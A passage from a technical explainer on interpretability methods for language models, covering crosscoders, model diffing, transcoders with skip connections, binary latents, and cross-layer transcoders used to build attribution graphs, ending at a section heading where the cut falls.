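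Instead of adding the lengths, one could take the square root of the sum of their squares. A latent with length 1 at four layers and value 1 has a penalty of 4 under the first rule and 2 under the second, while four single-layer latents have a total penalty of 4 under both. The second rule therefore favors merging such latents into one, and Lindsey and colleagues note that it gives a better trade-off between error and L0 over the whole model. They used the first rule in all their experiments. It keeps the loss comparable with that of separate SAEs and is better suited to finding latents that belong to one layer.

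Giving every layer its own weights makes a crosscoder large. For a model the size of GPT-2 Small, with 12 layers and 768 dimensions, a dictionary of 24,576 latents needs $12 \times 768 \times 24{,}576$ encoder weights, or about 226 million, and as many again for the decoder. The table compares this with the alternatives, leaving out biases and assuming that each encoding keeps 32 latents:

| Design | Latents stored | Weights | Active values per token |
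| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 separate SAEs | 294,912 | 453 million | 384 |
| Multi-layer SAE | 24,576 | 38 million | 384 |
| Crosscoder | 24,576 | 453 million | 32 |

All three need the same number of multiplications to encode a token at every layer. A crosscoder gives a much shorter description of the token than separate SAEs of the same width, but it saves no storage or compute.

Lindsey and colleagues compared a crosscoder with 18 separate SAEs on an 18-layer model. When the total number of latents was equal, the crosscoder had a much lower loss, so the layers share a lot of structure. But at large budgets it needed about twice as much training compute to reach the same loss. The crosscoder compared far more favourably when they counted active latents over the whole model, because a feature present at all 18 layers counts once in a crosscoder and 18 times in separate SAEs.

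Most crosscoder latents were strongest at one layer and weakened before and after it, often so gradually that they still contributed across much of the model. Their directions were more stable than chance but drifted considerably, even between layers where the latent stayed strong. A multi-layer SAE cannot represent such a feature with one latent, which probably explains some of Lawson and colleagues' result. The drift also varied widely between latents, so the tuned lens, which applies one map to everything at a layer, could correct only the part of the drift that features share.

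Since many latents fade within a few layers, restricting each crosscoder latent to a window of neighbouring layers might save compute. Lindsey and colleagues tried this and found no window size that kept most of the benefit with little compute. The loss improved steadily as the window grew, and a windowed crosscoder did about as well as a smaller full crosscoder that used the same compute.

### Causal forms

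The crosscoder above is acausal, meaning that it uses late layers as well as early ones to reconstruct the early ones. A latent's value may depend on something the model did not compute until layer 17, so the latent can't serve as an early step in an explanation of how the model computed it.

In a weakly causal crosscoder, each latent reads from one layer and reconstructs that layer and all later ones. If the 24,576 latents in the example above were divided evenly among the 12 layers, this version would need about 142 million weights instead of 453 million. It also shortens explanations, because when a latent at layer 10 responds to what a latent at layer 1 writes there, a researcher can trace the influence directly to layer 1 without passing through eight copies of the same feature. Lindsey and colleagues warn that this causal account probably differs from what happens in the model, where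 the intervening layers may have maintained or altered the feature.

Because of this restriction, a weakly causal crosscoder needed three to four times as many latents as an acausal one to perform equally well. For the same compute, it did slightly better than the acausal crosscoder and slightly worse than separate SAEs. Most of its compute goes into the decoder, so with code that skips inactive latents it might outperform both. Strictly causal crosscoders predict only what later parts of the model add. The best-known kind is the cross-layer transcoder, which a later section covers.

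A small causal crosscoder can also show what a single MLP changes. Lindsey and colleagues trained one to read the residual stream just before an MLP and reconstruct both that activation and the MLP's output. The latents fell into three clear groups, which contributed to the input only, to both, or to the output only. The output-only latents represent features that the MLP newly computes. One fires on words for uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional", and its strongest inputs are latents for individual words of this kind in particular contexts. Many of the latents that contributed to both had rather different directions before and after the MLP. MLPs may therefore pass features along largely unchanged but in a new direction, which would help explain the drift.

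### False differences between models

A crosscoder can also be trained on layers from different models. Lindsey and colleagues trained one with a million latents on the middle layers of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model from which it was fine-tuned. Most latents had similar decoder lengths in both models, but between four and five thousand belonged almost entirely to the base model, and about as many to the fine-tuned one. These model-specific latents could show what fine-tuning removed and added, which would be valuable for checking a new model's safety, but most had no obvious meaning. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, also found that such latents tend to fire often and mix several meanings.

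Some of the differences are false, and the L1 penalty creates them in two ways, the first of which is shrinkage. In the first section, an L1 penalty with $\lambda = 0.2$ reduced a feature's contribution by 0.1. A crosscoder applies this reduction in each model separately. If a feature has strength 1 in the fine-tuned model and 0.08 in the base model, its contributions shrink to 0.9 and 0, so the latent appears to belong only to the fine-tuned model.

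Second, the penalty is no lower for shared latents. A feature with strength 1 in both models adds 2 to the penalty whether one latent represents it in both or two latents, one for each model, always fire together. Training may produce the pair, and it would then look to a researcher as if fine-tuning had removed one feature and added another, although nothing had changed.

BatchTopK addresses both problems. It has no L1 penalty to shrink weak contributions, and it counts the shared latent as one active latent and the pair as two. In 2025, researchers comparing a base model with its chat version found both kinds of false difference in L1 crosscoders and far fewer in BatchTopK ones.

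Even a difference that crosscoder training reproduces reliably may not affect the model's behaviour. Fujisawa and Kondo, in *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, compared the small open model Qwen3-4B with a version fine-tuned on mathematics by reinforcement learning. Latents specific to one version recurred when the crosscoder was trained from different random weights. In a control test, a crosscoder given two identical copies of the base model's activations produced no such latents. But on 100 problems, removing the version-specific latents had no detectably more specific effect on the task than a random change of the same size.

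### Do crosscoder latents really span layers?

Long decoder directions at many layers suggest that a latent represents something the layers share. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, argue that this is misleading. They trained BatchTopK crosscoders with 16,384 latents on eight middle layers of four small models and measured how evenly each latent depended on those layers. Their measure, coherence, is

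$$c = \frac{\sum_\ell S^\ell}{\max_\ell S^\ell}$$

where $S^\ell$ is the latent's dependence on layer $\ell$. It runs from 1, when everything rests on one layer, to 8, when all the layers count equally. When $S^\ell$ was the length of the decoder direction, the average on Pythia-410M was above 7. They then set one layer's activation to zero at the crosscoder's input and took $S^\ell$ to be the relative change in the latent's value. By this measure the average was only about 2.

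The two figures can both be right, because decoder lengths show which layers a latent writes to, while the zeroing test shows which layers it reads from. Neighbouring layers hold much of the same information, so an encoder can often detect a feature from one or two layers even when the feature is present at all eight. A weakly causal crosscoder reads from one layer by design, so it would score exactly 1 on the zeroing test. The low figure therefore means that few latents combine evidence from many layers, but the features they represent may still be present at more than two.

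Demou and colleagues change the crosscoder in two ways. They no longer store a separate weight for every combination of dimension, latent and layer, but calculate each weight from three smaller tables:

$$E_{j,i,\ell} = \mathrm{Tr}\big(A_j\, B_i\, C_\ell\big)$$

Here $A_j$, $B_i$ and $C_\ell$ are small matrices for dimension $j$, latent $i$ and layer $\ell$, and $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries of their product. All latents share the layer matrices, so changing one affects every latent. The decoder has the same form. The second change is masking during training. Each layer's activation has a 5% chance of being set to zero at the input, but the crosscoder still has to reconstruct the original activation. With eight layers, about a third of tokens lose at least one layer, which penalises latents that read from a single layer.

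The table gives average F1 scores for sparse probing with a single latent, across six sets of labelled text:

| Model | Separate SAE | Plain crosscoder | Factorised | Factorised and masked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

The plain crosscoder did much worse than the SAEs on three of the four models and had the highest reconstruction error on all four. Its task was harder, though, because at the same sparsity setting it has 64 active latents, while eight SAEs have 512 between them. Factorising the crosscoder reduced its error by roughly 30 to 50%, but on Gemma the error was still higher than the SAEs' (2.03 compared with 1.58).

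These results don't support the idea that reading from too few layers was the main problem. Factorising alone gave the best scores on every model but left coherence at about 2. Masking doubled coherence but lowered the scores. That increase in coherence is unsurprising, because masking trains the crosscoder under almost the same intervention that the test applies.

The reason factorising helps is less clear. Demou and colleagues credit the structure it imposes across layers, but it imposes very little at the sizes they used. On GPT-2 Small, each latent's matrix $B_i$ contains 244 × 25 = 6,100 numbers, compared with 8 × 768 = 6,144 encoder weights per latent in the plain crosscoder. Smaller matrices on Pythia-410M, which restrict the weights much more, made both reconstruction and F1 worse. The benefit may come mostly from how training proceeds when latents share some weights, and the plain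 crosscoders may have trained badly. Each result comes from a single run.

Their evidence on readability is more favourable to masking. GPT-4o mini judged whether the tokens that most strongly activated each latent shared a meaning or only a surface pattern, such as being digits or closing brackets. The plain crosscoders had 128 to 405 latents whose tokens shared a meaning, while those with both factorisation and masking had 1,195 to 3,319. In the Gemma dictionary, examples with high coherence included latents for US states and cities and for verbs of advocacy, while those with the lowest coherence fired on digits or word fragments. But the counts do not include the factorised crosscoder without masking, so masking may not be responsible for the improvement.

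### How crosscoder latents interact

A crosscoder gives one list of latents for the whole stack of layers, but it doesn't explain how the model computes each layer from the previous one. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) measures part of that computation. Each neuron in an MLP sums the contributions of all the active latents and then applies a nonlinear function, so the latents' separate effects on its output don't add up to their combined effect. For example, if two latents contribute 3 and −2 to a ReLU neuron, its output is 1, whereas their separate outputs would be 3 and 0, which sum to 3.

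This matters less if one latent supplies most of a neuron's input. The interaction measure therefore finds the dominant latent for each neuron and token and counts every other latent's contribution as interaction. It weights these contributions by how strongly the neuron affects the MLP's output. The measure comes from an attempt to turn a crosscoder into a mathematical proof that the model performs well. Interactions appear in the proof as an error term, which for a whole model is still far too large for the proof to guarantee anything useful.

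The experiments used an acausal BatchTopK crosscoder covering 17 places in a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. On average, the dominant latent supplied only 30% of the total absolute contribution to a neuron. A training penalty on the average size of the other contributions raised this share to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error, and to 80% with an increase of about 20%.

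The researchers then removed everything except the dominant latent at each neuron in a middle layer. With a moderate penalty, this kept 63% of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. Latents trained with a stronger penalty were about as easy to describe as ordinary ones, but that penalty halved the quality of the full reconstruction at this layer.

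Interactions also show which latents work together. Grouping the 1,536 latents by how strongly they interacted gave 73 clusters. Given descriptions of a few members of a cluster, GPT-4o picked another member from five candidates 66% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Latents with similar decoder directions tended to be near-duplicates, but strongly interacting ones could have different meanings, such as an adjective and the context it appears in.

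The crosscoder itself described this model poorly. Even with every latent included, the share of performance it recovered fell from over 90% at the first layer to 13% at the last. The measure also covers only MLPs, so it leaves out interactions in attention.

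## What do transcoders and skip connections add?

A transcoder replaces an MLP to show how the MLP turns one layer's features into the next layer's. It has the same parts as an SAE, but it takes the MLP's input $x$ and predicts the MLP's output $y$. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) first tested the idea thoroughly in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. Their version keeps the plain SAE's equations and L1 penalty, but the error term becomes $\lVert y - \hat{y}\rVert_2^2$, where $\hat{y}$ is the transcoder's output.

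### Why the new target helps with tracing

With one SAE before an MLP and another after it, every connection between their latents runs through thousands of nonlinear neurons, so its strength varies between texts. In an example from Dunefsky and colleagues, a latent for Polish surnames activates a later latent in one text. From that text alone, a researcher can't tell whether Polish surnames always activate the later latent, or whether English surnames would too.

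Transcoders remove the neurons from the path. Each latent adds its decoder direction, multiplied by its value, to the residual stream, and the encoders of later transcoders read from that stream. The direct contribution of latent $i$ to latent $j$ in a later layer is

$$f_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

where $e_j$ is latent $j$'s encoder direction. Only $f_i$ depends on the text. The dot product comes from the trained weights and is the same for every text. If it is 0.5 and latent $i$ has a value of 4, latent $i$ adds 2 to latent $j$'s value before the activation rule. The computation is still nonlinear, but the nonlinearity now lies in whether each latent fires, which a researcher can observe.

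Attention heads can also carry a contribution from one token to another. The method accounts for this by multiplying the contribution by the head's attention weight and its fixed output matrix. It takes the attention weights as given, so it can't explain why the head attended to the source token.

The fixed part is useful even without any text. Dunefsky and colleagues compared the encoder direction of a first-layer latent with the embedding of every token in GPT-2 Small's vocabulary. The closest tokens included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests a latent for Eastern European surnames. They then tried to identify a latent in a later layer without reading the text it fires on. Its inputs came from latents for semicolons, years, surnames and an opening bracket, so they guessed that it fired on semicolons between academic citations, and confirmed this by checking the texts.

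They also studied how GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. Earlier work had found that the MLP in layer 10 was important for this task. In the transcoder for that MLP, the most relevant latents fired on certain ranges of years and raised the probability of the years that followed. When the researchers kept some latents or neurons and set the rest to zero, a handful of latents preserved most of the model's performance, but it took many more neurons to do as well. The transcoder never recovered the model's full performance. Performance even dropped when they included the 24th latent, which raised the probability of every year about equally.

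### The same output by another route

These explanations describe the transcoder. They describe the model only if the transcoder computes its output the same way the MLP does, and low error doesn't guarantee that.

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows that a transcoder can reproduce a function's outputs without computing them the same way. The target function takes the absolute value of each coordinate, which needs two ReLU units per coordinate, one for positive values and one for negative values. Transcoders trained on random inputs learned these units. But when 5% of the inputs were a single repeated vector, with ones in the first three places and zeros elsewhere, the transcoder learned an extra latent that fired on this vector and produced the whole output for it. The latents for the three coordinates stopped firing on that vector because one active latent is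 sparser than three. A parent latent stops firing under absorption for the same reason.

In an SAE, such a latent would still describe something present in the activation, but in a transcoder it misrepresents the computation, because the original function does nothing special with that vector. The transcoder might also behave differently from the original function on new inputs.

Penalising the difference between the transcoder's Jacobian and the original function's removed the extra latent. Computing both Jacobians in full would take a lot of computation for a real model, but multiplying each by the same random vector and comparing the results gives the right penalty on average. Olah describes the work as preliminary and doesn't expect a perfect match to be desirable in a real model, because superposition adds small effects to the Jacobian that a good explanation should leave out.

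### Adding a skip connection

A sparse transcoder also has a limitation that more latents can't remove. While a given set of latents is active, its output is a linear function of the input, plus a constant:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_{i \in A} d_i\,(e_i \cdot x + b_i) + b_{dec}$$

where $A$ is the set of active latents and $b_i$ is latent $i$'s encoder bias. If 32 latents are active, the input affects the output only through 32 numbers, so the linear map has a rank of at most 32. In a model with 768 dimensions, there are at least 736 independent directions in which a small change to the input has no effect on the output. An MLP's own response to small changes can have a much higher rank.

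An extreme case shows how much this can hurt reconstruction. Suppose the MLP copied its input, and the 768 coordinates were independent and normally distributed with equal variance. A transcoder with two latents per coordinate, one for positive values and one for negative, could choose the 32 coordinates largest in magnitude on every token, but these would hold only about a quarter of the variance. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the loss should be smaller in practice.

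The skip transcoder adds a learned matrix that runs straight from input to output:

$$\hat{y} = W_{dec}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}) + W_{skip}\,x + b_{dec}$$

The skip matrix can have full rank, so it would copy the input perfectly in the example above, and the latents could represent whatever a single linear map can't. For 768 dimensions, the matrix adds only about 590,000 weights, under 2% of the 38 million in a transcoder with 24,576 latents.

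Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, initialize both $W_{dec}$ and $W_{skip}$ to zero and the output bias to the MLP's typical output, so the skip transcoder initially predicts the same output for every token. An SAE's encoder can start as the transpose of its decoder because the SAE's output should resemble its input. This reason doesn't apply to a transcoder, since an MLP's input and output have no such relationship. The encoder doesn't change at the first training step because its gradient passes through the decoder, which is all zeros.

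### Do transcoders beat SAEs?

The researchers who proposed the skip transcoder in January 2025 compared it with an ordinary transcoder and with an SAE trained on the MLP's output. All three used the same model and training data. Readability was measured with fuzzing, a test in which a language model reads a description of a latent and judges whether the latent fires on a highlighted token. These are the results for Pythia-160M with 32 active latents:

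| Design | Fuzzing score | Rise in the model's loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAE on the MLP's output | 74.6 | 1.10% |
| Transcoder | 85.4 | 1.23% |
| Skip transcoder | 86.4 | 0.73% |

Changing the training target produced nearly all of the gain in readability, and the skip connection improved the model's predictions. The designs scored about the same on sparse probing. Absorption did not improve, which is expected because a transcoder, like a sparse autoencoder, needs fewer active latents if the latent for "short" also writes the output that belongs to "starts with S".

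The result for the ordinary transcoder helps settle an earlier disagreement. On GPT-2 Small and two Pythia models, Dunefsky and colleagues had found that transcoders did at least as well as SAEs on MLP outputs at equal L0, but they had tuned the learning rate on transcoders and used it for both. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) found the opposite on Gemma 2 2B, where transcoders raised the model's loss more than SAEs did. They suggested several possible reasons, including Gemma's gated MLPs, the JumpReLU rule and an error in either team's code. The January 2025 comparison still found the ordinary transcoder slightly worse on Pythia, whose MLPs have no gates, so the gates can't be the whole explanation. Adding a skip connection reversed that result, and Google DeepMind later adopted it in Gemma Scope 2.

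Some of the transcoder's eleven-point readability gain in the table may come from encoding the MLP's input, not from learning to predict its output. A latent's readability depends on when it fires, and therefore on what its encoder receives. In the table's comparison, the transcoder's encoder received the MLP's input, while the SAE's received the MLP's output. In an earlier comparison with a different model and different raters, Dunefsky and colleagues gave both encoders the MLP's input. They blindly rated 50 latents of each kind from Pythia-410M and judged 41 transcoder latents and 38 SAE latents interpretable, a difference well within chance.

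These results also don't show that transcoders beat SAEs trained on the residual stream, as most of the SAEs in earlier sections are. Those SAEs show what information the model holds at one point, while a transcoder shows what one MLP adds. Comparing their effects on the model's loss would also be misleading. Lieberum and colleagues point out that each MLP contributes only a small part of the residual stream, so a large error in its output is a small error in the stream. In Gemma Scope, SAEs on the residual stream raised the loss more than SAEs on MLP outputs did, even though both left about the same share of variance unexplained.

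### A test with known answers

A stronger argument for the new target comes from a model where the right answer is known. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer language model on children's stories. Each of its MLPs had 8,192 neurons, but only the eight strongest could fire on any token, so the MLP's output was exactly a sum of up to eight known vectors. Most of the neurons had a recognisable meaning, such as loud noises or the moral of a story.

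The researchers trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer, each with 8,192 latents, eight of them active. For each neuron's true output vector, they found the closest decoder direction. The average cosine similarity was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the SAE, and the transcoder's reconstruction error was about a quarter of the SAE's.

The SAE's result is surprising because its input was the same output it had to reconstruct, and the true vectors would have made a nearly ideal dictionary. Many other dictionaries can apparently reconstruct the outputs fairly well too, and the MLP's input provides extra evidence about which dictionary is right.

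This MLP had almost the same form as a TopK transcoder, which made the transcoder's task unusually easy. But the transcoder still did much better when Korznikov and colleagues allowed it only 4 or as many as 16 active latents, and when they used BatchTopK or nested dictionaries. With 4 active latents, its similarity was 0.66, compared with 0.38. The result doesn't show that a transcoder would recover the features of an ordinary MLP, where far more neurons are active at once.

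### Latents that copy neurons

If transcoders recover a sparse MLP's neurons, they might also copy neurons in ordinary models. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, looked for such copies in 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They counted a latent as a copy if both its encoder and its decoder closely matched the same neuron. In one transcoder, two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, copies made up 9% of the latents but 64% of all activations.

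The copies also accounted for nearly all of the transcoder's resemblance to the MLP's computation. At layer 22 of the same model, the cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was about 0.3. Keeping only the copies left it at about 0.3, and keeping only the other latents reduced it to 0.05.

Shabalin and Piotrowski calculated the highest similarity that any map of such low rank could reach. Keeping only the MLP's strongest neurons, at most as many as the transcoder had active latents, came fairly close to that limit. In late layers, the transcoders scored 0.1 to 0.2 lower than these neurons. Low rank therefore does limit similarity, but these transcoders had not yet reached that limit.

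Their results also weaken the case for replacing neurons at all. On 113 sparse probing tasks, single neurons beat single latents in every pair they tested, including two skip transcoders. For Gemma 2 2B, the average score was 0.872 for neurons and 0.802 for the skip transcoder, where guessing would score 0.5. They treated each neuron's positive and negative values as separate units, which earlier comparisons often did not do.

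Transcoder latents represented very specific things better than neurons did. For each of 1,500 common two-word phrases, such as "social security", the researchers picked the latent and the neuron that best detected it, then checked the text on which each fired most strongly. On Gemma 3 4B, that text contained the phrase for 76% of the latents and none of the neurons. Latents were also interpretable over a wider range of activation values, while neurons were about as interpretable as latents only at their strongest activations. It is unclear whether the model itself uses these phrases as units.

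### What the skip matrix leaves unexplained

The main objection to the skip connection is that its matrix performs computation that no latent represents. The matrix acts on every token, so a researcher who reads only the active latents misses that part of the MLP's work. A skip transcoder could also improve its predictions just by moving more of the work into the matrix. Unchanged readability scores don't resolve this objection, because they rate only the latents.

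A better reply is that the matrix is linear and doesn't interfere with tracing. If latent $i$ writes to the MLP's input, the part of its effect on a later latent $j$ that passes through the skip matrix is

$$f_i\,(e_j \cdot W_{skip}\,d_i)$$

and again only $f_i$ depends on the text. A researcher can therefore calculate how much of any connection the matrix carries. That still doesn't explain the connection, since a matrix of 590,000 numbers has no obvious parts to name.

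A linear map also can't respond to one feature only when another is present, so it leaves such conditional steps to the latents. It could move many features to new directions at once. The crosscoder trained around a single MLP suggested that MLPs do a lot of this, and using hundreds of latents to describe it would add little to an explanation. The skip matrix therefore seems fairly harmless, but none of these experiments examined which features it carries.

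Evidence is mixed on how much the skip matrix affects the model's predictions. On Pythia-160M, it reduced the rise in loss by about 40%. Shabalin and Piotrowski tried it on a different replacement for the MLP, made of the strongest neurons and a learned linear correction to their output. Adding a skip matrix brought the replacement's outputs closer to the originals, but not the model's predictions. The linear correction had been trained partly on those predictions, so it may have left the skip matrix little to improve.

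Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, replace the single dense matrix with many smaller ones that are active only on some tokens:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_t \phi(e_t \cdot x - b_t)\,U_t V_t\,x$$

Here $\phi$ is an activation function that determines whether transform $t$ is on, and $U_t V_t$ is a matrix of limited rank, between 32 and 512 in the experiments. A few active transforms can therefore have a combined rank in the hundreds or thousands. Unlike a skip matrix, each transform is active only under a condition that a person can interpret. For example, one was active on full stops and another on Spanish text.

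On a middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smallest of these models had lower error at equal L0 than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much compute. In a smaller language model, their Jacobians also matched the MLP's more closely than the transcoders' did. But L0 counts a transform of rank 512 as one active unit, the same as a latent with a single direction, so the comparison understates how much a person would have to interpret. The researchers found it much harder to explain what a transform does than when it is active. Some transforms in the computations they traced responded to words such as "is" and had no clear role.

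### How much does activation strength carry?

Even when a latent has a clear label, its activation value may carry information that the label leaves out. Many latents are easy to interpret when they fire strongly but respond to unrelated things when they fire weakly. For example, one skip transcoder latent in SmolLM2-135M, a small open model, fired strongly inside the comments that document Python code and weakly in many other kinds of text.

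Quirke and colleagues tried to remove this hidden information by allowing each latent only two values. TopK chooses the active latents as usual, and then every active latent's value becomes 1. This step has no useful gradient, so training uses the gradient of a smooth S-shaped curve instead. The team trained binary and ordinary skip transcoders on SmolLM2-135M with several settings of $k$ and three random seeds.

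The average binary latent was easier to interpret, but the reconstructions disturbed the model's predictions more. Some binary latents also fired extremely often and had no clear meaning. In one layer, the most frequent one fired on more than half of all tokens, while no latent in the ordinary version fired on more than 10%. When Quirke and colleagues weighted each latent's score by how often it fired, the binary versions often scored slightly worse than the ordinary ones.

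The weighting can make a large difference. Suppose 99 latents each fire on 0.1% of tokens and score 0.9, and one fires on half of all tokens and scores 0.5. The plain average is 0.90, but the weighted average is 0.57. The weighted average better reflects the scores of the latents active on a typical token.

Quirke and colleagues don't recommend binary latents for most purposes. They suspect that the information once held in weak activations had moved into the frequent latents, and that some mixing of meanings may be impossible to remove. Their results are also consistent with a less pessimistic explanation. Some features vary in strength, and binary latents can represent strength only by switching on in different combinations. Training might produce frequent latents to represent strength even if every ordinary latent had a single clear meaning.

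Other results were more favourable to binary latents. On sparse probing, they did worse at the first layer but better at the three later layers tested, for example 66.9 against 60.3 at layer 9. In a single run on the larger SmolLM2-1.7B, the binary version was more readable even with weighting, at 0.80 against 0.66. The skip matrix complicates all of these comparisons because it still passes on continuous values, so a binary skip transcoder restricts what the latents can express without removing information about strength from the output.

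## How do cross-layer transcoders trace a computation through the model?

One transcoder per layer is enough to trace a prediction, but the explanations get long because models often strengthen the same feature over many layers, and each layer's transcoder needs its own latent for it. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can replace these latents with a single one that reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used CLTs to build a method for explaining single predictions. They applied it to an 18-layer research model and to Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

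### The architecture and its size

Every layer $\ell$ has its own encoder, and each MLP's output is predicted by the latents of that layer and all earlier ones together:

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^\ell\, x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ lists the values of that layer's latents, and $\hat{y}^\ell$ is the predicted MLP output. All the layers train together on the loss

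$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_\ell \lVert y^\ell - \hat{y}^\ell \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_\ell \sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\,\lVert w_i^\ell \rVert\, a_i^\ell\big)$$

where $w_i^\ell$ joins all of latent $i$'s decoder directions into one long vector, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants. The tanh function grows almost in proportion to small inputs and levels off at 1. A strongly active latent therefore costs about $\lambda$ however strong it is, which brings the penalty closer to a count of active latents than L1 is.

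A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for a 12-layer model needs 12 encoder matrices. Latents in the first layer need 12 decoder matrices, those in the second need 11, and so on, for a total of 78. In general, $L$ layers need $L(L+1)/2$ decoder matrices, so a 36-layer model needs 666. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a CLT with 65,536 latents per layer on Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers and 2,048 dimensions. The CLT's 152 matrices contain about 20 billion weights, many times more than the model itself.

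### From transcoder to graph

Ameisen and colleagues turn a trained CLT into an explanation in five steps:

1. They replace every MLP's output with the CLT's prediction and leave attention running as usual. The result is called the replacement model.
2. They choose one prompt and run the original model on it. From this run they take the attention patterns and the factors by which the model normalises its activations, and hold both fixed.
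3. At every layer and token, they add the difference between the MLP's true output and the CLT's prediction, as a constant error term. This version, the local replacement model, gives exactly the original output on the chosen prompt.
4. They calculate the direct effect of every active latent, input token and error term on every later latent and on the output. These effects are the edges of an attribution graph.
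5. They prune the graph until a person can read it.

Freezing leaves each latent's activation rule as the only nonlinearity, so the effects in step 4 are linear. The edge from a source latent $s$ to a target latent $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} (d_s^{\ell})^{\top} J_\ell\, e_t$$

where $\ell_s$ and $\ell_t$ are the two latents' layers, $d_s^\ell$ is the direction that $s$ writes at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the target's encoder direction. The matrix $J_\ell$ covers every frozen route between them, through the residual stream and the attention heads. This is the formula for single-layer transcoders, summed over all the layers that $s$ writes to before reaching $t$. A target's value before its activation rule is exactly the sum of its incoming edges. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, an open-source version of the method, point out that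 one backward pass from a target gives all of these edges at once.

Even a short prompt can have millions of edges. To prune them, the program takes their absolute values and rescales them so that each node's incoming edges add up to 1. If 60% of the output's input comes from latent X, and half of X's input comes from latent Y, then Y has an influence of 0.3 through X. With the rescaled edges in a matrix $A$, the total influence over paths of every length is

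$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

The program keeps just enough of the most influential nodes to account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then does the same for edges with a threshold of 98%. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. On one prompt about an acronym, 55 nodes remained.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

One of the published graphs shows how Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" with 95. Arithmetic is convenient to study because the researchers could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and see which ones make each latent fire.

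The graph contains several parallel routes. On one, latents for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a latent for that pair of final digits, which then activates latents for sums ending in 5. Other routes estimate the size of the answer. For example, latents for numbers near 30 and near 59 lead to one for sums near 92. The routes combine at the end to favour 95.

The latent for the pair of digits exists because a latent can't detect a sum in one step. Before the activation rule is applied, a latent's value is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second. A latent for "the sum is 5" would have to fire on 1+4 and on 2+3. But its values on those two inputs add up to the same total as its values on 1+3 and 2+4, so it would also have to fire on at least one of these.

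To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the "ends in 6" latents in the original model. This suppressed the final-digit route, left the size route mostly intact, and changed the answer to 98. Reversing the "ends in 9" latents instead gave 91. The tens digit stayed the same both times, which supports the idea of separate routes, though the wrong final digits have no obvious explanation.

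The graph describes only this sum and may not show the model's general method. In a joint replication, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and researchers from several other organisations mention evidence that models place numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry. Graphs of addition show tables of digit pairs instead. The team suspects that sparse dictionaries "shatter" such geometric structures because training rewards them for preserving information but not its shape.

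### Agreement with the original model

For the 18-layer model, the largest CLT had 10 million latents. When it replaced all the MLPs, with no error terms, the resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues excluded easy prompts by testing only those that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. Mistakes also build up, because each layer's encoder receives activations that earlier predictions have distorted.

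The local replacement model always agrees with the original, but only because the error terms make it do so. The useful measure is how much of the graph depends on those terms. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the input tokens instead of to errors. Completeness is more lenient and gives credit for every node whose immediate inputs are mostly explained. In the example graphs that Ameisen and colleagues published, the two kinds of transcoder compared as follows:

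| Measure | Cross-layer | One per layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average path length from input to output | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Completeness | 0.80 | 0.78 |

Switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved average scores across many prompts more than any other change tested. With equal training compute, cross-layer transcoders did better on some measures and about as well on others.

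The paths are shorter mainly because the CLT merges repeated features. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph had a path of seven Copenhagen latents in a row, while the CLT needed only latents in layer 1. Such chains are common because the residual stream in many models grows from layer to layer, so a feature fades relative to newer information unless later layers keep amplifying it.

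On GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, the replication team also found that CLTs got better replacement scores than per-layer transcoders with the same number of weights, though not dramatically better. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that the two kinds behaved very similarly in an image model. Both stayed close to the original when they replaced late MLPs, and both got worse when they replaced every MLP for every part of the image.

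### What the intervention checks showed

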